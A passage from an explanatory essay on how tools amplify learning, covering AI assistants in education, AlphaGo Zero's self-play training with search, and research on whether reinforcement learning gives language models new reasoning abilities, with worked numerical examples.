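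Contractor and Reyes found signs that stronger students learn more from AI than weaker ones, as did Yi and colleagues. In most experiments where people could keep using the assistant while they worked, weaker performers gained more. The two patterns are compatible, because a weak student can submit a good answer without understanding it. An assistant may therefore make people's work more equal while widening the gap in what they know. Neither study's finding is firm, however, and the students in Texas who learned about language models with ChatGPT gained about equally whatever their grades.

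### A network that learned from its own search

Machines can keep what they gain from a tool more systematically than people can, because engineers can train them on the results. The system first solves a problem with the tool's help. Training then changes the system's parameters so that it gets closer to the same result without the tool, and the process repeats.

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program made by the AI company DeepMind and described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It had a neural network that looked at a position, gave each possible move a probability, and estimated who would win. The network's tool was an ordinary program that looked ahead. The parameters were random at first, so the network's opinions were worthless. Training worked as follows:

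1. For each position, the search program explored 1,600 continuations, preferring moves that the network rated highly or that had led to promising positions.
2. AlphaGo Zero, which was playing against itself, chose its move according to how often the search had tried each one.
3. When the game ended, the program applied the rules to decide who had won.
4. Training moved the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.

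Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 60% of its time on it. After training, the network might give the move 30% in similar positions. The next search then starts with better probabilities and can find something the previous one missed.

After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with its search and 3,055 when the network simply played the move it thought best. These are Elo ratings, in which a difference of *D* points gives the weaker player an expected score of

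1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

The difference here is 2,130 points, so the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Most of the playing strength still depended on the tool. But the network alone was rated 3,055, only slightly below the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. By the formula, the network would win about 37% of its games against that program, which did use search.

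This network could benefit from its search even with random parameters, partly because it didn't have to operate the tool. An ordinary program ran the search and called the network. A network with random parameters gets nothing from a perfect search engine, because it could write a correct query only by luck. Another reason is that every game of Go under these rules has a winner, so even games between random players gave the network wins and losses to learn from. Near the end of a game, the search could also reach finished positions and determine who had won, regardless of the network's output.

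AlphaGo Zero used no games played by people, but it still received a lot:

- the rules of Go, including a perfect way to work out the result of any move
- a scoring method that always identified the winner
- a search procedure that people had designed and tuned
- a network designed for grids, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game
- enough computing power for millions of games

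None of this specified which moves were good. Samuel had given his checkers program a list of factors that might matter, but AlphaGo Zero's network had to learn its own.

Few problems outside games offer such good conditions. A business can't replay last year 29 million times, and often nobody can say for certain whether a decision was right. Mathematics and programming come closer, because a program can check a numerical answer or run code. This is why much of the reinforcement learning of language models uses mathematical and programming problems.

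### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning rewards a language model for right answers among its own attempts, which suggests that the training can only make the model repeat what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the pass@*k* of models before and after such training. Pass@*k* is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right.

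The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them when both had many attempts, often dozens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more likely to use lines of reasoning they already had, but had also made them lose some others. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, could add new lines of reasoning.

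In a hypothetical example of this, a model can solve 80 of 100 problems before training, each with a 5% chance per attempt. After training, it can solve only 60 of them, but each with a 70% chance.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 42% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 30 | 63% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who needs one good answer. The untrained model has a wider range, but a user benefits from it only if they have a way to recognise the right answer among a hundred attempts.

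Allowing many attempts also rewards lucky guesses. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular test for language models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer within 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as right only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the exam even when the number of attempts was very large. But another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how reliable its judgments were.

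Others argued that earlier training had been too short or had used the wrong problems. *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on a wide variety of tasks. On some kinds of puzzle, the original model failed on every attempt while the trained one succeeded. The improvement was greatest where the original model had been weakest, and on some mathematics problems that the original already handled well, training didn't widen the range it could solve. Failing every time also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because one that fails 256 times in a row could still be right about once in 85 attempts.

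Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by controlling what the model knew. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name. They then rewarded it for correctly applying one operation to the result of another. Afterwards the model could also handle longer chains of operations, which it had never practised. Models rewarded only for single operations didn't learn to do this. So the model learned a general way of combining operations through reinforcement learning, though it needed to know the operations first.

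*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why both sides could find support. Its experiments used artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when the problems were slightly too hard for it. It added little when the model could already solve them, and it failed when earlier training had given the model nothing to build on. The gains can look modest when examined closely, as with the small search agents, where much of what one agent learned was to finish with a valid answer.

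The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because making old abilities more reliable can create new ones. As in the search loop, a model that becomes more reliable at each step can start to complete tasks it almost never completed before, and training can then reward it for completing them. Lin and Xu also prove that a model can get beyond its own lines of reasoning by running programs. Some of the results can then be used as training material for the next round.

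### When repeated amplification becomes construction

The worked model of tools shows what repetition can add. A user knows a fraction *k* of the answers, and a tool that never misleads it recovers a share *rs* of the rest. If training lets the user keep half of each gain, then after one round

new *k* = *k* + ½(1 − *k*)*rs*

Suppose *k* starts at 5% and *rs* is always 20%. The user knows 67% of the answers after 10 rounds, 88% after 20 and 99.5% after 50. Each round is ordinary amplification, and the first adds less than 10 points, but together they turn a user that knows almost nothing into one that needs almost no help. If *s* is zero, the user stays at 5%.

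The assumption that *rs* stays at 20% is a strong one, because a tool with a fixed stock of answers can't keep it there. If the tool holds a fifth of what the user doesn't know at the start, the user can learn those answers and reach 24%, but then has nothing more to learn from it, like someone who has memorised a telephone directory. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero's search used the network's evaluations, so the tool improved along with its user. Gentner and Christie describe something similar in children, whose growing relational ability lets them learn words that extend that ability further.

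The process also needs a way to tell improvement from error. If AlphaGo Zero had judged its games by its own estimate of who was winning, it could have come to favor bad moves more and more strongly. Students who copy an assistant's answers may be copying good ones, but they have nothing to correct if they never commit to an answer of their own. Students who try a problem before asking do roughly what the network did when it rated the moves before the search began.

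Repeated amplification amounts to construction when the parts couldn't do the task at the start but the finished system can. AlphaGo Zero meets this standard for Go. Its network started out random, with no knowledge of the game, and a search guided by that network played badly. But with the rules and a great deal of computing, the two produced a network that plays well without search. The result is skill at one game, though, not the ability to solve many kinds of problems.

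Language models have the wider ability and also start from random parameters, but their training text is full of things that people worked out, which makes it an enormous store of what Gregory called potential intelligence. A trained model no longer needs that text, just as an educated person no longer needs the textbook. If relying on other people's stored work disqualified the model from being intelligent, it would also disqualify Dennett's Gregorian creatures.
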